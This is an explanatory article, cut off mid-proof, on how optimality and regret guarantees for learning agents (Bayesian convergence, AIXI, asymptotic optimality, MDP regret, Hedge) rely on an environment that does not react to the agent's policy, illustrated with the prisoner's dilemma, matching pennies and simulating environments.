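# When optimality guarantees for learning agents fail because the environment contains the agent

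## Agents, environments and optimality guarantees

A learning agent chooses actions, observes what follows, and uses its observations to choose later actions. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, gives them a numerical reward to maximize. Theorists in reinforcement learning and the neighbouring fields of online learning and game theory have proved many theorems showing that some agent is optimal or nearly so. One premise of these guarantees is that the environment responds to actions by a fixed rule, which does not depend on which policy or algorithm the learner runs. This independence assumption is easy to overlook because it is not explicit in the notation.

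The assumption that an environment responds only to an agent's actions, and not to how the agent chooses them, often holds. A chemical reactor responds to a temperature setting in the same way whichever program chose it. People and other programs can respond to what they know or expect of the agent. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the assumption as standard in classical reinforcement learning. They note that it fails when human drivers anticipate the driving style of an autonomous car, or when users of a recommendation system adapt to what they know of its behaviour.

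### The basic definitions

An agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The history is the record of everything up to that point:

$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$$

A policy is a rule that maps everything the agent has seen so far to probabilities over its next action:

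$$\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

In this sense, a whole learning algorithm counts as one policy, a fixed map from histories to actions. It may act differently on day 100 than on day 1, but only because the history has grown.

The environment is everything that turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards, including any other agents:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$$

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) both use this general form. The environment may respond to anything the agent did earlier, however long ago. The more familiar Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action, is a special case.

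The value of a policy in an environment is the discounted reward it can expect from some point on:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front keeps value on the same scale as a single reward, so an agent that receives 2 at every step has value 2. A policy is optimal in $\nu$ if no other policy has a higher value in $\nu$. This comparison relies on the independence assumption because it changes the policy but holds $\nu$ fixed.

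An agent rarely knows its environment. A Bayesian agent starts from a list of candidate environments, gives each a prior weight $w(\nu)$, and predicts with their weighted average, the Bayesian mixture:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$$

After each percept, the agent multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the percept, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a slot machine pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. It initially assigns probability 0.5 to a payout. After one payout, the weight on the 80% candidate rises to 0.8, and the agent assigns probability 0.68 to another payout.

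### Bayes-optimality and regret

An agent is Bayes-optimal if it maximizes expected reward under its own prior, updated on its observations. In the notation above, its policy is optimal in $\xi$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this policy with the one that is optimal in the true environment. An agent with a bad prior can be Bayes-optimal and still perform badly forever, so Bayes-optimality implies little about performance without an assumption about the prior. The usual assumption is realizability, which requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses the agent considers. In games, the corresponding assumption is a grain of truth, which means that the agent's prior assigns positive probability to what the other agents actually do.

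Regret, which can be defined without a prior, is how much more reward the best alternative in a reference class would have earned than the learner did. In online learning, the reference class often consists of policies that always repeat one action, and a typical theorem bounds the regret by a quantity that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T}$, then after 10,000 rounds it is at most 100, or 0.01 per round, and the per-round bound keeps shrinking as $T$ grows. Asymptotic optimality is a related guarantee that, in the limit, the agent's expected future reward matches that of an agent that knows the true environment.

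The phrase "would have earned" is ambiguous because the environment might have responded differently to a different action. External regret holds the environment's actual moves fixed, while policy regret includes how the environment would have reacted.

### Two games

Two small games are enough to illustrate these ideas for most purposes. Game theorists call a policy a strategy and a reward a payoff. In each table, the row player's reward comes first.

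In the prisoner's dilemma each player cooperates or defects:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player gets more by defecting whatever the column player does: 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same is true for the column player. So if both players reason this way, each gets 1, though each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any payoffs in the same order give the same dilemma in a single round. Some theorists also require mutual cooperation to give each player at least the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. These payoffs meet that condition, because players who took turns exploiting each other would average 1.5, less than the 2 they get from steady cooperation.

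In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, give the loser a payoff of −1, where this table gives 0. The difference shifts and rescales the payoffs without changing the game. The players' interests are exactly opposed, and whichever player can predict the other wins.

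A best response to the other players' policies is a policy that earns at least as much against them as any other. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response whatever the other player does. In matching pennies, the best response depends on the opponent. If the column player shows heads 60% of the time, the row player's best response is to always show heads, which wins 60% of rounds.

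A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each player's policy maximizes that player's payoff "if the strategies of the others are held fixed" (Nash, 1951). Nash introduced the idea in *Non-Cooperative Games* and proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomize. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Matching pennies has none without randomization, because whatever sides the players choose, the loser would have won by switching. In its only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability ½, and each wins half the time whatever the other does.

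Learning algorithms rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so theorists also use the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. If both players of matching pennies show heads 51% of the time, the column player could gain 0.0102 per round by always showing tails, and the row player could gain slightly less by always showing heads. Their policies therefore form an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.0102.

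### When a responsive environment is harmless

Suppose the agent repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a policy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. Although this opponent responds to everything the agent does, it is an ordinary environment, because its rule is a fixed function of the history and the agent can compute what each policy would earn. Constant cooperation has value 2. Constant defection earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so its value is $3(1-\gamma) + \gamma = 3 - 2\gamma$, which is less than 2 when $\gamma$ exceeds ½. A sufficiently patient agent that knows the rule will therefore cooperate. The definition of value accounts for the opponent's reactions because the expectation is over the histories that the policy and the opponent produce together.

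The same device works widely. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe an adversary who reacts to the learner as one who prepares a full list of loss functions before play begins. Each function takes the learner's whole sequence of actions so far as its input, so the list already covers every reaction and the adversary loses no power by committing in advance. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* likewise allows the policy and the environment to depend on the complete history. If other agents' policies are given, one can also merge those agents with the rest of the world into a single environment as seen by one agent, which Leike and colleagues call its subjective environment. They stress that this is an ordinary environment, so single-agent definitions apply to it.

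The trouble starts when a change of policy brings a change of rule. Let the opponent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma draw its action from the same policy as the agent, and let $p$ be the probability with which that policy cooperates. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $2p$ on average, and defecting earns $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. Defection is better by exactly 1, whatever $p$ is. But the policy as a whole earns

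$$p \cdot 2p + (1-p)(1+2p) = 1 + p,$$

which is highest when $p = 1$. The policy that always cooperates earns 2, and the policy that always takes the better-looking action earns 1. Each calculation is correct. The comparison of actions holds the opponent at $p$, and the comparison of policies lets the opponent change along with the agent.

Each policy $\pi$ now has its own environment $\nu_\pi$, rather than all policies sharing a single $\nu$. A theorem that ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$ in $\nu_\pi$ gives no information about how much reward an agent would get if it adopted $\pi'$, because the agent would then be in $\nu_{\pi'}$.

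In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues show how this could mislead an ordinary experiment. In their example, an autonomous car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive driving style, and other drivers do not know which it is using. The careful style will probably do better overall, with fewer accidents but somewhat longer trips. The manufacturer then puts thousands of careful cars on the road. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start to cut them off, so trips take much longer than the experiment suggested and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment accurately measured the effects of careful driving, but only among drivers who did not expect it. Bell and colleagues add that most of a car's surroundings still respond only to what the car does, and they think most real cases are similarly mixed.

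### Agents outside and inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace such difficulties to a picture of agency in which the agent stands outside its world. They illustrate it with Alexei, who is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold every version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and her own choice is one of the facts about that world. The paper calls agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

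Their formal model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. It is Bayes-optimal for a simplicity-weighted prior over all environments that a computation can approximate from below. No computer program can implement AIXI exactly, which makes it more computationally powerful than the computable environments it is meant to master. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every course of action. An agent inside the environment cannot do this in any straightforward way, because a complete model would have to include the agent and the model itself.

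Embeddedness matters for guarantees because a world larger than the agent can contain things that resemble the agent, watch it or know how it works.

### Five kinds of dependence

An environment can depend on the agent in at least five ways.

- It reacts to past actions. Tit-for-tat defects today because the agent defected yesterday.
- It contains other learners. An opponent in matching pennies keeps a running count of the agent's heads and tails and adjusts its own play to the count.
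- It contains reasoners as powerful as the agent. Two Bayesian agents play matching pennies, and each tries to work out what the other will conclude.
- It contains copies of the agent or predicts its policy. The other player in a prisoner's dilemma is a second instance of the same program.
- It reads the agent's source code. An opponent inspects the agent's program before the game and cooperates only if the program is going to cooperate.

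One opponent can fall under several of these headings. For example, a copy of a learning agent is both a learner and exactly as powerful as the original.

An environment of the form $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$ can react to past actions, as tit-for-tat does. It can also include other learners, since a learning algorithm is a function of its history. But other learners violate a more restrictive assumption that many practical algorithms need, which is that the same action in the same situation keeps having the same effect. Meulemans and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning improves a policy based on what earned reward in the past, while the other agents are also learning and have since changed their behavior. They report that this leads to poor results in practice, especially in social dilemmas.

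An agent has difficulty forming hypotheses about an environment that contains equally powerful reasoners. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other. The problem is also circular, because the best policy for one agent depends on the other's policy, which depends in turn on the first agent's.

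When an environment contains copies of the agent, predictors of it, or programs that read its source code, the environment can depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. Bell and colleagues model this explicitly by letting rewards depend on the state, the action and the policy. A theorem about environments of the form $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$ does not cover this larger rule, even though the rule could also be called fixed. Bell and colleagues also note that extracting exact action probabilities from a program may be infeasible, in which case the environment can only estimate them by running the program many times.

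However, an environment that runs the agent's program can respond to behaviour that never takes place. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the environment, after each action, simulates the agent on an altered history where every past reward is zero. The reward is 1 if the simulated agent takes the same action as the real one, and −1 if not. Two agents with the same history can therefore take the same action and receive different rewards, because they would have acted differently given the altered history.

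## How to find the independence assumption in a guarantee

The independence assumption is usually in a theorem's definition of a class of environments, or in its comparison between the learner and some alternative. A reader can find it in most guarantees by asking four questions.

- Which environments does the theorem cover, and could one of them contain this agent? A theorem about computable environments covers an opponent only if some program can compute the opponent's moves. If the opponent is a copy of the agent, then the agent has to be computable as well.
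- What is the comparator, and would the environment have behaved the same way towards it? Most guarantees subtract what the agent earned from what some other policy would have earned. The difference means little if the other policy would have faced a different rule.
- Can the agent undo its mistakes? A learner finds out what an action does by trying it, so a guarantee about long-run reward needs an environment where no single trial is fatal.
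- Does the result hold only on the path the agent actually takes? An agent can predict the consequences of its own behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about everything it never tries.

Fatal mistakes and untried actions weaken guarantees in ordinary environments too, but other agents make both more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an opponent might cooperate until the agent first defects and then defect forever, so a single experiment causes a permanent loss. Much of what matters about an opponent is also how it would respond to moves the agent never makes.

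### Convergence of Bayesian predictions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on which much of the theory of Bayesian agents rests. A process $P$ generates a sequence, and a forecaster predicts it with a distribution $Q$. Suppose that every event with probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability 1, the two sets of predictions converge:

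$$\sup_A \big|\,Q(A \mid x_{<t}) - P(A \mid x_{<t})\,\big| \to 0$$

Here $A$ can be any event, including one about the infinite future. A Bayesian mixture satisfies the condition whenever the true process is one of its candidates, because the mixture gives every event at least $w(P)$ times the probability that $P$ gives it.

Absolute continuity requires more than giving positive probability to every finite sequence of observations. A forecaster who is certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time meets that weaker condition. But if the coin actually lands heads two thirds of the time, more than half the flips will be heads in the long run. The forecaster gives that event probability zero, and the predictions never converge to the true probability.

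When the forecaster is an agent, $P$ is the process that its policy and the environment generate together. That process may include opponents who react and learn, so the theorem covers many cases. But $P$ has to satisfy the condition for the particular $Q$ that the agent uses. If another agent chooses its moves by reasoning about $Q$, then $P$ changes whenever $Q$ does. Adding the opponent's present behaviour to the list of candidates changes $Q$, and the opponent may then behave in a new way that is not on the list.

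The theorem also applies only to the history the agent actually experiences. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, uses it to show that a Bayesian agent learns the value of whatever policy it follows if the true environment is among its candidates, but the agent need not learn the value of any other policy. A gambler who always plays the left of two slot machines will learn how often that machine pays out, but may be wrong about the other one forever.

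### AIXI's optimality

Marcus Hutter's original case for AIXI included two optimality theorems. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. It is also balanced Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher average value across the class when the average is weighted by AIXI's own prior. Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal".

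The result about averages follows almost immediately from the definitions. A policy's value in the Bayesian mixture is the weighted average of its values across environments, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes this average. MIRI calls the point "fairly trivial". The average also depends heavily on the prior, and a misleading prior can make AIXI perform about as badly as any policy could.

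Pareto optimality does not depend on a prior, but Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends their proof to policies that randomize. Suppose that policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then differ, so after some history $\pi$ takes an action $\alpha$ with higher probability than $\tilde\pi$ does. The proof then constructs a "buddy environment" that produces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is $\alpha$ and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the supposition.

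A program for the buddy environment needs only a finite list of percepts and one action, so the environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not. Every policy, even one that always repeats the same action, is therefore Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. The argument works because such a class is large enough to contain a buddy environment for every policy, and none of these environments reads or predicts a policy.

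AIXI's hypothesis class leaves out environments where it would interact with another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, and that any deterministic environment in its class must be computable. If an environment showed the agent the moves of a second, deterministic AIXI, a program for that environment would also compute AIXI, which no program can do.

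Leike's thesis proves the stronger result that no program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that always eventually settles on the right answer. The difficulty is that finding out whether two actions are exactly equally good may take infinitely many steps. A policy that only has to come within some fixed $\varepsilon$ of the best value avoids this problem, and a program can approximate such a policy in the limit.

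When two AIXIs play each other, each is thus missing from the other's hypotheses, and the convergence theorem does not apply to either. MIRI notes that every existing optimality result for the actions of AIXI or its variants assumes realizability. Without that assumption, the only remaining result is a bound on how much worse AIXI predicts than any computable predictor.

### Asymptotic optimality

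In symbols, asymptotic optimality in a class of environments means that, for every $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0,$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve from the history $h_{<t}$ onwards. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI does not meet this standard. At some point it judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring, and if a better option opens up afterwards, it never finds out.

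Thompson sampling does better. The agent repeatedly draws an environment at random according to its current weights, then acts optimally for that environment for long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected gap tends to zero in every environment of a countable class if the agent starts with positive weight on all of them.

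The comparator is weak in that it starts from the history the agent has already produced, so the agent's earlier mistakes count against both the agent and the comparator. Once the agent has fallen into a trap where every action earns nothing, it is optimal by this definition. Leike adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to enter the traps, since one of them might contain something valuable. The definition also places no limit on how badly the agent does over any finite number of initial steps.

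The independence assumption is in the subscript $\mu$, which is the same for the agent and the comparator. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the opponent draws its move from the agent's own policy. If they play many rounds, an agent that comes to defect every time will earn 1 per round, and no one can earn more against an opponent who always defects. The agent is therefore optimal in the environment it has created for itself, although constant cooperation would have earned 2 per round.

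### Regret in Markov decision processes

Peter Auer and colleagues proved in 2009 that in a Markov decision process, a learner who starts without knowing the transition probabilities can keep its regret after $t$ steps to

$$\tilde{O}\big(d\,S\sqrt{A\,t}\big),$$

for a process with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The diameter $d$ is roughly the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to any other. The tilde means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those, a process with 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5 gives a bound of 0.1 per step after a million steps and 0.01 per step after 100 million.

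The guarantee compares the agent with the policy that is best from the start, counting the rewards that policy would have earned in the states it would have reached. This makes the guarantee stronger than asymptotic optimality, but it requires that mistakes be reversible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows why with two environments. In one, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and action β to a reward of 1 forever, and in the other the effects are swapped. Whichever action the agent tries first, in one of the two environments it earns 1 less than the best policy at every step from then on. The agent cannot get back, so the diameter is infinite and the bound does not apply.

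The independence assumption is that the table of transition probabilities is fixed, and other learners usually violate it. Leike observes that learning agents are not Markov, because what they do next depends on more than the latest observation and action.

One could try to repair this by making the other agent's memory part of the state, but Arora and colleagues note that the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the memory. Suppose an opponent responds to the agent's last 20 moves, each chosen from two options. There are 1,048,576 possible memories, and the agent can get from any one to any other in 20 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1 per step. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound improves on that only after roughly 900 trillion steps. If the opponent never forgets anything, no state occurs twice, and the bound gives no guarantee.

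### The Hedge bound

Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire devised, chooses one of $N$ options in each round and then receives the loss of every option, a number between 0 and 1. In round $t$, it gives option $i$ the weight $w_t(i) = e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}$, where $L_{t-1}(i)$ is the option's total loss so far, and picks each option with probability proportional to its weight. The learning rate $\eta$ controls how quickly options with high losses become unlikely.

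*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the following bound on the expected regret after $T$ rounds, for $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$:

$$R_T \le \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

The proof is short and shows where the environment comes in. Let $W_t$ be the sum of all weights at the start of round $t$, so that $W_1 = N$, and let $\bar\ell_t$ be the algorithm's expected loss in that round. A standard inequality for bounded random variables gives

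$$\ln \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \le -\eta\,\bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Adding this up over all rounds gives an upper limit on $\ln W_{T+1}$. For a lower limit, the sum of the weights is at least the weight of the best option $i^*$, so $\ln W_{T+1} \ge -\eta L_T(i^*)$. Putting the two together,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \bar\ell_t - L_T(i^*) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the chosen value of $\eta$ turns the right-hand side into the bound. A simpler argument in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) yields a bound exactly twice as large.

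According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), a bound of this kind requires only that losses are bounded, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate. But the proof uses the same losses for the algorithm and for the best option. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) states the independence assumption explicitly. An "oblivious adversary" generates all the rewards upfront, and which action is best does not depend on what the algorithm chose. Against an opponent who reacts to earlier moves, the inequality still holds for the losses that actually occurred, but it then bounds external regret and not policy regret.

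| Result | Environments covered | Comparator | Where the independence assumption enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence of Bayesian predictions | Any process that is absolutely continuous with respect to the forecaster's distribution | The true probabilities, on the path played | The process must still meet this condition if other agents react to the forecaster's distribution |
| AIXI's optimality | Environments that a computation can approximate from below | Other policies, averaged with AIXI's own prior | The class has no environment that contains AIXI |
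| Asymptotic optimality | A class that includes the true environment | The best policy from the agent's current history onwards | The best policy faces the same environment as the agent |
| Regret in Markov decision processes | Fixed transition probabilities, finite diameter | The best policy from the start | Transitions depend only on state and action |
| Hedge bound | Every sequence of losses between 0 and 1 | The best single option | Each option's losses would have been the same if the learner had used it throughout |

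### An environment that does the opposite

A simple construction shows how badly a learner can do when its environment contains a copy of it. Let $A$ be any deterministic program that reads a sequence of bits and guesses the next one. The environment runs its own copy of $A$ on the bits so far and then produces the other bit:

$$z_t = 1 - A(z_1 \dots z_{t-1})$$

$A$ is wrong in every round, so after 10,000 rounds it has made 10,000 errors. At least half the bits in the sequence are the same, so guessing the more common bit every time would have produced at most 5,000 errors. The regret of $A$ is therefore at least 5,000, or half an error per round, and it stays at least half an error per round however long the game goes on.

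For example, let $A$ guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and guess 0 when there is a tie. $A$ first guesses 0, and the environment produces 1. Now 1 is more common, so $A$ guesses 1 and the environment produces 0. The counts are then tied again, so the same two rounds repeat. The resulting sequence, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, has a simple pattern, but $A$ guesses every bit wrong.

A cleverer program would also fail, because the argument assumes only that $A$ is deterministic and that the environment can compute $A$'s guess in time. If $A$ is computable, the environment is computable too, so every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. The predictor inside AIXI makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence of bits, but this is possible only because no computable environment can run it.

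*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* credits Shane Legg with an example for predictors that output probabilities, in which the environment always produces a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most ½. After 20 rounds, the predictor has given the actual sequence a probability of at most about one in a million. It gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero, even though the environment was certain to produce it. Absolute continuity therefore fails, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply.

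How many errors another program would have made depends on whether the environment copies $A$ in particular or whichever program is playing. If it has $A$ built in, a program that always guessed the more common bit would have made at most 5,000 errors. If it copies whichever program is playing, the same program would have been wrong 10,000 times, like every other deterministic program. The external regret of $A$ is the same in both cases, because the calculation uses the bits that actually appeared.

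A learner can protect itself by randomizing, for example by running Hedge with two options, "always guess 0" and "always guess 1". With $N = 2$ options and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the bound on expected regret is $\sqrt{5{,}000 \times \ln 2}$, or about 59. The environment may know the program and all its probabilities. It still counts as oblivious, because Hedge's probabilities depend only on earlier losses, so the environment could compute its whole sequence before the game starts. Its most damaging strategy is to produce the less likely bit each time, which forces at least 5,000 errors on average. The better constant guess makes at most 5,000 errors, so Hedge's expected total is between 5,000 and 5,059. In a single run, the total will typically be within 50 or so of that expectation.

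This protection disappears if the environment has access to the coin flips before it produces its bit. Given its coin flips, a program is deterministic, so the environment can again make it wrong 10,000 times. The proof of the Hedge bound fails at the step where it averages over the algorithm's choice while holding the losses fixed. That step is valid only if the losses in a round do not depend on the flip in that round. Programs usually get their random numbers from a generator that starts from a stored number, the seed. A copy of the program that starts from the same seed will make the same choices.

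### Environments that simulate the agent

In the diagonal argument, the environment uses a copy of the learner to make it fail, but an environment can also use a copy to decide how much to reward the agent, as in the earlier example of the altered history. That example comes from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, where Samuel Alexander and colleagues study such "extended environments" in general. An ordinary deterministic environment computes the next percept from the history $h$ as $\mu(h)$, while an extended one computes it as $\mu(\pi, h)$ and can run the agent $\pi$ on any history.

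One example is a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent earns 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, the agent's action has no effect. The environment simulates the agent in a room with a button, and the reward is −1 if the simulated agent pushes it and 1 if not. An agent that always pushes earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, and an agent that never pushes earns 0.5.

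Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each. Q-learning averaged a reward of −0.45 per turn, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) −0.47, A2C −0.50 and PPO −0.24. These results make sense from the learner's point of view, because pushing the button is better by 2 whenever there is one, and all actions are equally good otherwise. An agent that always pushes therefore has no regret if one holds the simulated agent's behaviour fixed, but it still earns 1 less per turn than an agent that never pushes.

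Extended environments can even distinguish two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. For example, one agent might always take action $a$, while the other does the same, except that it would take $b$ after one particular history in which it had already taken $b$. The second agent never takes $b$ in an ordinary environment, because that history never occurs there. But an extended environment can run each agent on that history and reward only the one that takes $a$. Alexander and colleagues prove that the agents' scores can differ in this way, whereas a theorem about ordinary environments must give both agents the same guarantee.

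The same paper describes a way to take advantage of this, called a "reality check". The modified agent first checks whether it would have taken the past actions in its history. If so, it acts as before, and if not, it repeats its very first action. The change makes no difference in ordinary environments, but in extended environments it makes the simulated agent's behaviour much simpler and the rewards that depend on that behaviour easier to predict.

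Alexander and colleagues tested the idea on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They added a penalty whenever the agent's choice differed from that of a simulated copy. In one version the copy had seen only zero rewards, and in the other it had half the agent's learning rate. Over 10,000 episodes, repeated with ten different seeds, the reality check significantly improved the performance of both DQN and PPO. The experiments required making the algorithms' random choices reproducible, so that a copy with the same training would act exactly like the original. Under that condition, randomizing would not have protected either algorithm from an environment designed to do the opposite of whatever the agent chose.

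## Choosing a regret measure when the environment reacts

Hedge keeps external regret low even against an opponent who reacts to the learner's earlier moves. But the learner may still earn only half of what it could have, because external regret ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different moves. Policy regret includes those reactions, but it is harder to keep low, and no learner can keep it low against every opponent.

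Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$, which may depend on all of the learner's actions so far. External regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)-u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big],$$

and policy regret is

$$P_T=\max_a\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a,\dots,a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big].$$

External regret and policy regret both compare the learner with a single action $a$ repeated throughout. External regret inserts $a$ into the learner's history one round at a time, while policy regret replaces the whole history with $a$ in every round.

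### A thousand rounds against tit-for-tat

Suppose a learner plays 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. If it always defects, it earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999, for a total of 1,002. The opponent cooperates once and defects 999 times, and no fixed action does better against those moves than defection. But if the learner had always cooperated, the opponent would have done the same, and the learner would have earned 2,000.

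| Learner's policy | Reward | Best fixed action against the opponent's actual moves | External regret | Best fixed action if the opponent reacts | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1,002 | Defect: 1,002 | 0 | Cooperate: 2,000 | 998 |
| Always cooperate | 2,000 | Defect: 3,000 | 1,000 | Cooperate: 2,000 | 0 |

External regret ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Policy regret ranks them correctly, but zero policy regret does not mean that the learner did as well as possible. Cooperating for 999 rounds and defecting in the last would have earned 2,001, but policy regret here compares the learner only with fixed actions, which excludes that policy.

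No policy could have earned the 3,000 in the table, because that would require defecting every time against an opponent who responds as if the learner had cooperated. Arora, Dekel and Tewari make this objection to external regret in general. Against a reactive opponent, external regret compares the learner with a situation in which the opponent responds to one sequence of actions while the learner plays another. A bound on external regret still holds, but it has no natural interpretation.

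A learner can reduce its external regret by making the alternatives worse. Arora, Dekel and Tewari comment that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the opponent makes every action worth 0 in the next round. A learner that keeps taking this action earns almost nothing, but it has almost no external regret because every other action would also have earned almost nothing in the same rounds.

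Published guarantees "against adaptive adversaries" are therefore easy to misread, as Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) warn in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*. Their example is EXP3, a relative of Hedge for learners that see only the reward of the action they took. Its external regret against reactive opponents is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, but such opponents can force policy regret proportional to $T$ on any learner.

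When the opponent reacts, even external regret can depend on how the learner randomizes. *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (2016) studies a learner that responds to a random sample of past rounds. Its external regret stays low against reactive opponents if it draws fresh random numbers in every round, but can grow in proportion to $T$ if it uses a single stream of random numbers throughout.

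### How much the opponent remembers

An oblivious opponent sets rewards that depend only on the current action, so external and policy regret are the same. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the example of an investor who trades too little to move the market. If every trade costs a fixed commission, the reward also depends on which stock the investor held the day before. This is a case of bounded memory, where an opponent with memory $m$ responds to the current action and the $m$ actions before it. Tit-for-tat has a memory of 1. A fully adaptive opponent can respond to everything since the first round.

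The choice of regret measure depends on how long the learner's actions continue to have an effect, which may be longer than the opponent's rule suggests. Consider an opponent who cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. Although this rule uses only one round of history, a single defection by the learner makes the opponent defect in every later round, because each of the opponent's own defections triggers the next. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that an early move can have effects far beyond $m$ rounds in this way, even if both players' rules have finite memory.

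Against fully adaptive opponents, Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$. Let $y$ be the action that the learner is most likely to take first, and $p$ the probability that it does so. Every action pays 1 in the first round. From the second round on, every action pays 0 if the learner's first action was $y$, and 1 otherwise. The learner expects to earn $1+(1-p)(T-1)$, while repeating any other action would have earned $T$. Its policy regret is therefore

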